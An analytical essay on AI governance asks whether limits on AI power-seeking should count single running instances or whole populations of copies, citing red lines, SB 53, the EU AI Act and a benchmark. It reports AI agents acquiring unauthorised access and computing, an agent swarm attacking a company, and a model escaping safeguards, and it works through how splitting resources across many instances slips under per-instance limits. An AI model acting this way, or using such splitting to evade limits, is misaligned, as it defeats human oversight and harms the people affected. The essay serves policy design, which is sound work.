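# Counting power-seeking by AI agents: single instances or whole populations of copies

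## What a power-seeking trigger is and what it could count

A halt trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that when met obliges AI developers or governments to stop specified AI training. Some proposed conditions concern capability, such as whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon. A power-seeking trigger is met when AI systems have acquired money, computing power or access to other people's computers to a degree that the parties regard as dangerous. Anyone who writes such a trigger has to choose both an amount and the unit it applies to. AI systems run as many copies at once, so a limit can apply to what each running copy has or to what many copies have between them, and the same facts can trigger a halt under one limit but not the other.

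### One job and eighteen instances

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026), an article by two law professors and a philosopher, describes an ordinary job for AI agents in 2030. A phone app offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the user taps "Yes." The AI system behind the app, a fictional Claude 6.1-Agent, starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them measure the network, others consult a service that runs on another company's AI, and a batch of small, cheap AIs probes the router's settings. Twenty minutes later, a voice assistant reports that the connection could be 60 percent better, and the AIs that did the work then vanish.

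The *model* here is Claude 6.1-Agent, a trained AI system identified by its weights, the numbers that training produced. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the text it is working from), task and tools. Eighteen instances of Claude took part. The first is the orchestrating instance, because it divides up the work. It started the other seventeen, which are *subagents*, instances that another instance starts to do part of its task. The user is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Deployment* is when a company puts a trained model to use. One model can have many deployments, each with its own instructions and tools, such as this phone app and a bank's customer-service desk.

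An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools. It may consist of one instance or several, which makes agents hard to count. Arbel and his co-authors ask whether the Claudes in their story are one agent, since they began as identical copies, or 18, since each has its own task and memory. The answer matters because, three months later in the story, two FBI agents come to the door. One or more of the AIs had entered default passwords and routed the household's traffic through nearby networks, including a defense contractor's.

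Seventeen copies is a modest number even now. Arbel and colleagues note that the developer of Kimi K2.5 advertises swarms of up to 100 subagents. A swarm is not inherently sinister. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* defines it as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, and gives the example of a hospital whose agents fetch patient records and coordinate admissions.

### What a halt trigger does

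Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that the two countries could keep without trusting each other, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In a halt trigger, the condition is the warning sign and the halt is the brake. The parties agree to link the two before anyone knows whose AI system will meet the condition first.

Two AI companies paused or delayed work on their models in the autumn of 2026, but neither did so because of a trigger of this kind. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI chose to stop after the event, at what it called a competitive cost, and no agreement bound its rivals to stop as well.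 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident or suspected incident lay behind the delay, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports.

OpenAI has since moved closer to the idea. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, its leaders argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Business Standard describes the plan as safeguards that developers must have in place before their systems cross successive thresholds. Those thresholds concern capability, though, and the counting problem is milder for capability because it belongs mostly to the model. Testers can examine one copy in a laboratory, and most of what they learn applies to every other copy, since all the copies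 have the same weights. What an AI system has acquired, however, depends on what happened to each instance after deployment, and can differ completely between two instances of the same model.

A halt can apply to training new models while existing ones keep running. A proposal in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* would end production of chips that can train frontier models but let factories keep making chips that only run approved ones. Under a training-only halt, the instances that set off a power-seeking trigger might still be running the next day, with everything they had acquired. Somebody would have to shut them down or recover the money separately. The halt would guard against the next model, which might be better at acquiring power.

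### Why agents acquire resources

The standard reason to expect power-seeking is that money, computing power and continued operation usually help an agent reach its final goal, whatever that goal is. A capable agent therefore has a reason to get them even if nobody asked it to. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's version, that "power is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives", almost by definition. An agent with enough power could also keep people from correcting it, which helps explain why the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of scientists' meetings, included power-seeking among the things no AI system should do in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*.

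Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it. He writes that more money would serve many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The catastrophic version of the argument also requires that agents pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He examines the leading informal and mathematical arguments for that claim and finds that none establishes it. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic, concludes that there is at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he doubts how much it predicts about an agent whose goals are unknown, except where the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

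Thorstad's objection is less damaging to a halt trigger than to a forecast, because the trigger responds to what AI systems have actually acquired. If scruples keep agents from exceeding the limit, it never fires. The objection still matters for where to set the limit. If wanting some extra resources doesn't by itself lead an agent to seek control, then one agent slightly exceeding the limit is weak evidence of danger, and a very low limit would halt training for little reason.

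*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) estimates how often current models seek power, which it defines as attempting to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task needs. The researchers had models administer an isolated Linux computer, with ten tasks in a row in a single conversation. One task is to create an account called "auditor" that can only read log files. A model that creates the account and also gives itself full administrator rights without a password has gone beyond the task, and an AI judge should flag it. Across seven frontier models and 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate per model ranged from 0 to about 5 percent after correction against human judgments. When the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, the method caught it every time, so the low rates are unlikely to be due to the method missing obvious cases.

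Still, these are rates for one agent in one conversation. Even a 1 percent rate would mean about ten such acts in every thousand tasks if it carried over to everyday work, which is doubtful because the test's tasks were chosen to offer some temptation. The test also doesn't cover what agents may do when they can message each other, as some 700 OpenAI agents could when they joined the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

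### What an instance can hold

An instance's *holdings* are the resources it can use, whether or not it legally owns them: computing power, money, credentials, system access and influence over people. An instance that can spend from its principal's bank card holds that money, and it may be fully authorized to spend it.

Computing power is the most basic of these because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, an AI system cannot run without it. More computing power also allows more copies. Money buys computing power and most other things; Azarm and colleagues give siphoning funds to buy cloud credits as an example of resource acquisition. Credentials are passwords, keys and certificates. In another of Azarm and colleagues' tasks, the warning sign is a model that sets up remote login as instructed but also adds its own key to the administrator's account so that it can get back in later. System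 access is what an instance can already reach and change, such as a payroll database. Influence is the vaguest of these. An instance that advises thousands of customers, or whose advice a manager always follows, can bring things about without a password.

Only some of these holdings can be added up across instances. A thousand instances with $2,000 each in separate accounts have $2 million, but a thousand instances that share one account of $2,000 have $2,000. Similarly, a thousand copies of one password give no more access than one copy. There is also no obvious way to convert control of a hospital's computers into a sum of money. More data may not solve this problem, because Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options an agent might face. Which of two options gives more power can therefore depend on what the agent wants. His theorem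 is about an agent's choices and not a regulator's accounts, but a regulator who put all holdings on a single scale would probably have to settle some comparisons by convention.

What a trigger counts also depends on its baseline. Azarm and colleagues measure the gap between what an agent took and what it needed, whereas a limit in dollars applies to everything the agent has. If an instance needs $2,000 to book a family's holiday and has exactly that much, it has no excess by their measure, but the full $2,000 counts towards a dollar limit.

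### A thousand instances with $2,000 each

Money is the easiest holding to count, so it makes the simplest example. Suppose a halt trigger sets a limit of $10,000 for each instance, and 1,000 instances hold $2,000 each in separate accounts. Together they hold $2 million, which is 200 times the limit, but the trigger doesn't fire because each instance holds only a fifth of the limit.

This is a *per-instance trigger*, which compares each instance's holdings or acts with a limit. A *population trigger* compares the combined holdings or acts of a *population* with a limit, where a population is any set of instances considered together, whether or not they coordinate. A population limit of $1 million would halt training in this example. But it would miss a single instance with $12,000, which crosses the per-instance limit but adds little to a total of that size.

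*Splitting* means dividing holdings among more instances so that each stays below a limit, whether or not that is the purpose. An orchestrating instance that hands out a large purchasing job will routinely split its budget, so the thousand small accounts need not be an attempt to evade the limit.

Whether anyone should worry about the $2 million depends on how much the instances hold, how many of them hold it, and whether those holders act as one. These three questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can vary independently.

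| Case | Total held | Number of holders | Do they act as one? | Does any holder exceed $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance manages a company's account | $2 million | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| One orchestrating instance gives 1,000 subagents $2,000 each | $2 million | 1,000 | Probably | No |
| 1,000 households each give a shopping assistant $2,000 | $2 million | 1,000 | Probably not | No |
| One instance has a larger budget than usual | $12,000 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

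A per-instance trigger gives the same result for the subagents and the shopping assistants, and so does a population trigger that adds up everything. But the orchestrating instance may be able to direct the subagents' whole $2 million to one end, and nobody can easily do that with the households' money. The subagents are a *group*, a population whose members coordinate or are under common control. (The assistants are a less clear case if they all run on one model, since identical weights might lead them to the same choice without any message between them.) The number of instances holding the money also matters, because shutting down the one instance that manages the company's account deals with all $2 million, while shutting down one subagent removes a tenth of a percent.

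Acting as one is the hardest of the three to establish. Arbel and colleagues explain it with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, the law has to treat them as two people, because punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's wrongdoing and pass her money to Betty before anyone can seize it, so the law has to treat them as a single agent. If twins of this second kind hold $9,000 each, neither crosses the $10,000 limit, although $18,000 is available for anything either of them wants. It is hard to tell which kind of twins two AI instances resemble, because instances with different goals can behave alike and instances with the same goal can behave differently.

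A population trigger therefore needs an *aggregation rule* for deciding whose holdings to add together. The rule could, for example, cover all instances of one model, all instances working for one principal, or all instances that coordinate. The trigger also needs *attribution*, which means establishing which instance did something and which principal, model and group it belongs to. Attribution fails in the story of the home network. The AI that approved one of the routes had identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", but when the user asked around afterwards, nobody claimed it.

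## The unit counted in current red lines, laws and company policies

Scientists, lawmakers and AI companies have written many rules about dangerous AI. Each rule applies to some unit, such as an AI system, a model, a training run, a cluster of chips, an incident or a number of users. Most of these rules are not halt triggers, but anyone who drafts a trigger will probably start from their wording and could adopt the same unit without noticing.

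One case shows how the rules differ. Suppose 1,000 instances of one model each work for a different business. Within the same three months, each instance spends $200 of its business's money, without permission, to rent an H100 (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) for 100 hours at $2 an hour. The rentals injure nobody, and few of the businesses notice. Together, the instances spend $200,000 and obtain 100,000 hours of chip time, about as much as 46 chips running nonstop for three months would provide. Nobody knows whether the instances coordinated.

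### Red lines for an AI system

The red line closest to a power-seeking trigger comes from the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing. Under it, "No AI system" should act to "unduly increase its power and influence." The statement doesn't define "AI system," so the term could mean an instance or the model. If it means an instance, each one gained $200 worth of computing, which is unauthorised but hard to call a dangerous increase in power. If it means the model, one system gained the equivalent of 46 chips.

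The Beijing scientists' red line on replication covers a system that can make "exact copies of itself" without human approval. But it doesn't address what the copies go on to acquire, and in this case the businesses started the instances themselves. Another of the scientists' red lines covers a system that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about its dangers. Nobody could show consistency from one conversation, so anyone enforcing that line would at least have to look at many.

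Later statements repeat the call for red lines but don't specify the unit to be counted. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a meeting in Venice later in 2024, calls for developers to demonstrate to national authorities that "the systems they develop or deploy" won't cross red lines like the Beijing ones. Scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines again, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. That September, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which seeks an international agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026. The signatories didn't specify what the red lines should be, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out.

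The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas where participants in a discussion wanted red lines, though not all of them agreed on the details. The areas include loss of control and autonomous control of critical infrastructure. A red line on infrastructure might avoid part of the counting problem, because if AI runs a power grid without people, it may not matter much whether one instance does it or a thousand do.

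The United Nations' scientific panel on AI presented its first report in September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, the panel describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The rentals don't fit that description if each business can shut down its own instance, but no single business can stop all 1,000. The model's developer could, if all the instances run on its servers. The panel's description leaves open whether people must be able to stop one instance or all of them. The same month, the leaders of Finland and Norway called for a legal ban on selling AI systems that fail safety and control tests. Such tests would take place before release, when none of the 1,000 instances had started work.

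### Draft treaties that add up chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty whose first article would ban parties from developing or deploying superintelligence by any means. The ban would be standing, not triggered by a warning sign, because MIRI reasons that a superintelligence must not break out "even once." An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would likewise impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

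MIRI's draft does contain two rules for adding things up, and the first applies to training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the limits in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training. A training run above 10²² operations requires monitoring. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, is illegal above 10²³, and all training is illegal above 10²⁴. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so 100 hours on one chip provides at most 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about one twenty-eighth of the amount that requires monitoring. The 1,000 rentals together provide up to 3.6 × 10²³. If they all contributed to one post-training run, that run could use more than three times the legal limit. If each instance used its chip for a separate purpose, none of the training limits would apply.

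The second rule counts hardware. *Article II* of MIRI's draft, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, defines a "covered chip cluster" as AI chips with a combined capacity above that of 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place or if the connections between them are fast enough. The instances have 46 chips running on average, nearly three times the threshold, but whether those chips count as part of a covered cluster depends on where they are. In a large commercial data centre, they are already part of one, along with thousands of chips that other customers rent. If they are scattered over many small sites with slow connections, they do not form a cluster.

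This rule does count a population, but the population consists of chips. An inspector can check it because chips have a location, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a post that introduces the draft. However, If Anyone Builds It's *article v chip consolidation* acknowledges that a country might hide some of its chips from inspectors. As a measure of power-seeking, a count of chips also leaves out who uses them. The count would be the same if the businesses had rented every chip themselves.

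### SB 53 and the single incident

California's SB 53 (2025) regulates the developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish certain information and report serious incidents, but the law doesn't require anyone to halt training. Its central term, "catastrophic risk," means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident." The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

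At $200,000 and no injuries, the rentals are far below that level of harm. The wording would matter more if each instance stole $2 million. The total would then be $2 billion, twice the limit, but each theft would be only 0.2 percent of it. Lawyers for the state could argue that the thefts were a single incident because one flaw in one model caused them all. The developer could answer that there were 1,000 victims on dozens of different dates. The law doesn't define a single incident, so either side might win.

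The duty to report has the same weakness. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, in most cases death or bodily injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that lawmakers narrowed the list for that purpose. The fourth kind is more promising because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk." A thousand small deceptions could be good evidence that a much worse one is coming. But the instances in this case deceived their customers, if they deceived anyone, and the provision only covers deception of the developer.

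SB 53 has rules for adding up computing power and revenue, but not incidents. The total for computing power includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. Some duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the law counts a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates", meaning companies under common control. A developer therefore can't escape those duties by splitting into subsidiaries. California's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "incident".

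New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53, and its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same, including the single-incident requirement. The rentals fall outside that definition for the same reason, and the larger case is just as uncertain.

Many scientists also use the word "incident." In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The body would also "record and track containment failures," according to a passage quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The 1,000 rentals might not count as either, since each is small and the instances may have had permission to use the internet.

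The number of incidents depends heavily on who counts them. dpa-AFX treats the Hugging Face breach as one incident, although it attributes the breach to a swarm of more than 1,200 agents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, the Hindustan Times reports. The 1,000 rentals come to about 11 a day, so this one model would roughly double the Centre's count if the Centre learned of every rental and recorded each one separately. Recording them all as one event would hardly change the total.

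The same newspaper notes that loss of control can happen suddenly or build up gradually as people monitor an AI system less closely. A limit on single incidents suits the sudden kind better.

### European users and company models

The EU's AI Act comes closer to measuring how widely a model has spread. It places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model has such risk. The list includes the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

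Counting users is a poor substitute for counting instances, however, because a single business can run one instance or 10,000. If the 1,000 businesses in this case were all in the EU and were the model's only customers, they would be a tenth of Annex XIII's threshold of 10,000 business users, and that would be equally true if every instance had behaved perfectly. Annex XIII is useful for deciding which models deserve attention, but it doesn't measure what their instances have acquired.

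The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, deals with power-seeking more directly. Its safety chapter describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model", and lists power-seeking as one possible source. It also tells companies to consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI models or systems. A company that signed the code should therefore treat the rentals as evidence about its model, and evidence of coordination would make the rentals more serious. But the code sets no total at which the company would have to stop.

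Company policies mostly concern what a model can do. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to ZDNet Korea's (2026) account of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. These include conditional promises to stop development or tighten security if a model crosses a threshold, for example by helping to make a biological weapon or by replicating on its own. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on such capability thresholds. Anthropic weakened its promise to stop in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, February 2026).

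Renting a chip takes little skill, so 1,000 rentals would not cross a capability threshold. One threshold in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework does account for many copies. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which implies many instances working at once. But this threshold measures how much the instances help with research, not the resources they hold.

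| Text | Unit | Do the 1,000 rentals meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red line on power-seeking | An AI system | Unclear |
| UN panel on loss of control | An autonomous AI system | No for each instance; unclear for all together |
| MIRI draft, training limits | A training run | Only if the chips served one run |
| If Anyone Builds It, cluster limit | Chips in one place or on fast connections | Only if the chips form part of a cluster |
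| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A single incident | No; unclear if the thefts are much larger |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered users | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A model | Unclear; no total to compare them with |
| Company frameworks | A model's capabilities | No |

### Whether a rule about a model covers its copies

SB 53 treats a frontier model's evasion of human control as a possible route to catastrophe. Arbel and colleagues criticise the law for not specifying how to attribute that evasion when an AI system has millions of instances, starts subagents or shares its weights with other deployments. They see the same gap in AI companies' technical work. Anthropic tries to give Claude good goals, but "Claude" could mean the original model, each customised deployment or each conversation.

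One could reply that a rule about a model already covers all its copies. The copies have the same weights, so if any one of them evades control, the model has evaded control. This is a good reply for any rule that a single act can break. If a red line prohibits an AI system from copying itself without approval, the first instance to do so has crossed it, whatever the other 999 do.

The reply is much weaker when the rule contains an amount. A rule can cover every copy without limiting their total, just as a speed limit applies to each car separately. "No model may hold more than $10,000" could therefore limit each instance or all the copies together. Anyone who wants it to limit the total has to write that into the rule.

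Even then, a total for each model would miss groups that use several models. Suppose that one orchestrating instance directs all the rentals, but 400 of the instances run on one company's model, 350 on another's and 250 on a third. The models' totals are $80,000, $70,000 and $50,000, so none exceeds a limit of $100,000 per model, although the group has spent $200,000. Such a group would be even harder to deal with under SB 53. If the third model took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, it isn't a frontier model, and the law only encourages its developer to report incidents. The law also excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. Each of the other two developers could then argue that another company's model was responsible for the harm.

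When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run copies on their own computers, and the developer may never find out what those copies do. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident. People can also retrain their copies until the copies behave quite differently from the original. A regulator would then have to decide whether a retrained copy is still the same model, and the law's provision on fine-tuning covers only changes that "the developer" makes. If the regulator decides it is the same model, the holdings of 1,000 strangers' AI systems go into one total, and the original developer may have to halt training because of copies it can neither see nor shut down.

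## Limits on each instance and how splitting defeats them

A per-instance trigger avoids the problem of strangers' copies because nobody has to add up holdings across instances. The trigger fires if at least one instance reaches the limit, so only the largest holding matters. Under a limit of $10,000, one instance with exactly $10,000 halts training, but a million instances with $9,999 each do not.

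### The case for a limit on each instance

This kind of limit is easy to apply. A bank or cloud company that can read one instance's balance knows whether that balance has reached $10,000, without knowing how many other instances exist, who runs them or whether they coordinate. Governments that distrust each other would also find it easier to settle a dispute about one balance than a dispute about which instances belong together.

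When one instance breaches a limit, investigators can start with its logs, its model and the principal who gave it the task, and they can freeze its account the same day. Attribution can still fail, as it did in the story of the home network, but they have to trace only one instance rather than a whole group.

The breach can also be good evidence about the model. Suppose an instance with $2,000 to book a holiday opens new accounts, moves money into them without permission and ends up with $12,000. One instance took every step, so its logs show what the model is disposed to do with that task and those tools. Other copies have the same weights and might do the same in a similar position. A successor trained in the same way might too, which is a reason to stop training that successor. The $2 million that 1,000 households gave to their shopping assistants is not evidence of this sort, because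 the assistants didn't take it. An instance that runs a company's $2 million payroll is far over the limit but has shown no such disposition, so a careful drafter would count only what an instance took beyond its authorisation.

Finally, a per-instance trigger doesn't fire just because a product is popular. Suppose a shopping assistant runs one instance per customer, and each instance holds $200. A population limit of $1 million would halt training when the five-thousandth customer signed up, and few companies would agree to a limit they could reach through sales alone.

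Applying a rule to each instance separately loses little protection when a single act breaks the rule, as with a ban on self-copying. A limit on an amount is easier to get round, because a group of instances can divide the amount among its members.

### Five million dollars and 501 instances

Suppose a group holds R in total and shares it equally among n instances. Each instance then holds R/n, which is below the limit T whenever n is greater than R/T. If the group holds $5 million and the limit is $10,000, R/T is 500. The trigger would fire with 500 instances, which would hold exactly $10,000 each, but not with 501, which would hold about $9,980 each.

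Lowering the limit doesn't help much. At $1,000 the group needs 5,001 instances, and at $100 it needs 50,001. A lower limit also starts to interfere with ordinary work, because at $1,000 the instance with $2,000 for a family holiday would halt frontier training by itself.

Splitting can happen without anyone planning it, because ordinary agent software delegates to subagents, partly for speed and partly because each instance can keep only so much text in its context. If a purchasing department with an $800,000 budget used 100 subagents, each might get $8,000, and none would reach the limit. Good security practice also keeps each subagent's holdings small, because it means giving each one only the money and passwords its task needs, to limit the damage from one faulty instance.

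The orchestrating instance might still set off the trigger, because it holds $800,000 if it can spend the whole budget or take money back from its subagents. But the department could issue a separate payment card to each subagent and let the orchestrating instance send only instructions. A limit in dollars doesn't measure the influence that the orchestrating instance would still have over all 100 subagents.

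Banking law punishes people who split cash deposits to avoid a reporting requirement. A trigger that also depended on purpose would not fire for the purchasing department or for a group whose purpose nobody could prove.

### What an extra instance costs

Deliberate splitting is worthwhile only if the extra instances cost less than the group would lose if the trigger fired. At $5 each, the 500 extra instances needed to go from one to 501 would cost $2,500, or 0.05% of the $5 million.

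If the group would lose everything when the trigger fired, splitting pays as long as 500 × c is less than $5 million, or c is less than $10,000. This break-even cost equals the limit whatever the group's total, because the group needs about R/T extra instances, and c × R/T is less than R whenever c is less than T. A larger fortune therefore costs no more to hide, relative to its size, than a small one. If the group would lose only 1 percent of its money, the break-even cost falls to 1 percent of the limit, or $100.

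A halt to training might not reduce the group's money, but its members might still lose something else, such as a planned successor. If that loss is a fixed $50,000 and each extra instance costs $5, splitting pays for any total below $100 million, so the cost of extra instances deters splitting only for very large holdings.

A regulator could raise c by charging a fee to register each instance. The fee would have to be about $10,000 to stop a group that stood to lose everything. At that rate, the user with the slow internet connection would owe about $170,000 for seventeen subagents.

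Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, analyse a similar choice for people who can create false identities. In their example, participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to how many identities each has. Each identity costs 0.1, and the other participants have three between them. Someone with one identity gets a quarter of the reward and nets 2.4, while someone with two gets two fifths and nets 3.8. The most profitable number is 14, and a second identity is worth adding unless identities cost more than 1.5 each. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna point out that designers of economic rules usually assume, without saying so, that extra identities are infinitely expensive. A per-instance trigger rests on the same assumption, which doesn't hold for software that starts seventeen copies to fix a router.

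### Sybil attacks

If splitting is easy, regulators might check whether apparently separate instances really are separate. Computer scientists have studied this problem since *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named it. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store data for each other. Such a system keeps copies of a file on several machines so that one hostile machine can't destroy the file. In a Sybil attack, one machine poses as several, so all the copies may end up on it.

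Without a trusted authority, two identities can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proves that a machine with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten machines, and that a single machine can pass as any number if the tests take place one after another, because it can reuse its resources for each test. He concludes that a large system can't reliably tell identities apart unless a central authority vouches for them.

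AI instances are a harder case in one respect, because each of the 501 is a separate running copy rather than a forgery. If the group has the computing power to run them all, they could all pass the puzzle test at the same time. A central authority could give each one a genuine certificate, but with $9,980 per instance, a per-instance trigger still wouldn't fire. The authority would also have to record who controls them.

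His point about tests in sequence also applies to balances. If an inspector checks accounts one at a time, an instance with $18,000 can pass half of it to another instance before its own account is checked and take the money back afterwards.

### Auctions and bankruptcies

Economists have also looked for rules under which extra names bring no advantage, even when nobody can check names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if every bidder does best by bidding honestly under one name, whatever the others do. They show that the well-known Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction is not false-name-proof. In that auction, each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces what the other bidders get.

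Suppose one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. Bidding under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12, the value the rival would otherwise have gained. If the bidder instead uses two names and bids 7 for a different good under each, the payment falls. If either name were absent, the rival would win and gain 12, but with both present, the other name gains 7. Each name therefore pays the difference of 5, and the bidder gets both goods for 10. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this type can be false-name-proof and also always give the goods to the bidders who value them most.

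Creditors of a bankrupt firm can also gain by splitting. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, gives an example with $400 to divide among creditors who claim $100, $200, $300 and $400 (dollar signs added). Under a rule derived from the Talmud, when the sum to divide is this small, creditors get equal amounts, except that none gets more than half its claim. The largest creditor receives $125. If it splits its claim equally between two subsidiaries, they receive $87.50 each, or $175 in total. When there is $700 to divide, the smaller creditors can gain by merging instead.

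Dividing the money in proportion to the claims removes the incentives to split and to merge. The largest creditor has 40 percent of the claims and gets $160 whether it splits or not. O'Neill (1982), in *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud*, showed that only the proportional rule removes both incentives, given a few other conditions such as equal treatment of equal claims. De Frutos later proved that those conditions are unnecessary.

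### Why only the total resists splitting and merging

A halt trigger is simpler than an auction or a bankruptcy court because it only has to produce a yes or a no. If its drafters require that answer to stay the same whenever a group splits one holding into several or merges several into one, the answer can depend only on the group's total holdings.

Any two lists of holdings with the same total must get the same verdict, because each can be merged into a single holding of that total and, by the requirement, merging does not change the verdict. For example, holdings of $9,000 and $3,000 merge into one holding of $12,000, and so do three holdings of $4,000. Both lists therefore get the verdict that a single instance with $12,000 would get.

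A $10,000 per-instance trigger does not meet the requirement, because it fires for the single instance but for neither list. A limit on the average holding also fails, because splitting lowers the average.

Limiting the requirement to identical copies makes no difference. Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, show that only the proportional rule resists merging and splitting by identical creditors, provided the claims are positive rational numbers. The equivalent argument for a trigger splits every holding into single cents, so that any two lists of holdings with the same total become the same list.

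*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) extends the bankruptcy results to claims of several kinds. Merging instances adds their dollars together and their chip-hours together, so a trigger that splitting can't defeat can depend only on the total of each kind. The proof doesn't show how to weigh dollars against chip-hours, and it doesn't apply to holdings that don't add up across instances, such as a shared password.

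The requirement is arguably too strong, since nobody gets under a per-instance limit by merging. It might be enough that splitting can never cancel a halt, and some measures have this property without being totals of holdings. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, consider paying Bitcoin miners in proportion to the square root of their computing power, and find that miners would gain by splitting. A group trying to stay under a limit, however, wants a low score. If a trigger added up the square roots of holdings, one instance with $10,000 would score 100 and four instances with $2,500 each would score 200, so splitting would bring the halt closer.

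Even under the weaker requirement, if $10,000 held by one instance halts training, then $10,000 split among any number of instances must also halt it. Five households whose shopping assistants hold $2,000 each would be enough. The drafters could raise the limit to $1 billion to leave room for popular products, but a single instance could then hold $999 million without halting training. No limit on the total held by every instance in the world can tightly restrict one powerful instance while leaving room for millions of ordinary ones.

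The drafters could avoid this problem by adding up only the instances that belong together, but they can't use the proof to identify those instances. The proof starts from a list of holdings, which can be the same for one group's subagents as for shopping assistants used by unrelated people. Splitting also still works when the regulator misses some of a group's instances. If the group keeps half its money with those instances, its counted total falls by half.

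The proof also doesn't show that the total measures danger. Small holdings can combine into more control than their sum would suggest, and $5 million can be less useful in 501 accounts than in one if the instances can't agree on how to spend it. Even instances that coordinate may have to send thousands of messages, which take time and which investigators might find. A drafter who thinks these differences are large has a good reason to reject the requirement and to treat one instance with $5 million as more dangerous than 501 instances with the same total.

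## The comparison with cash deposits kept below the reporting threshold

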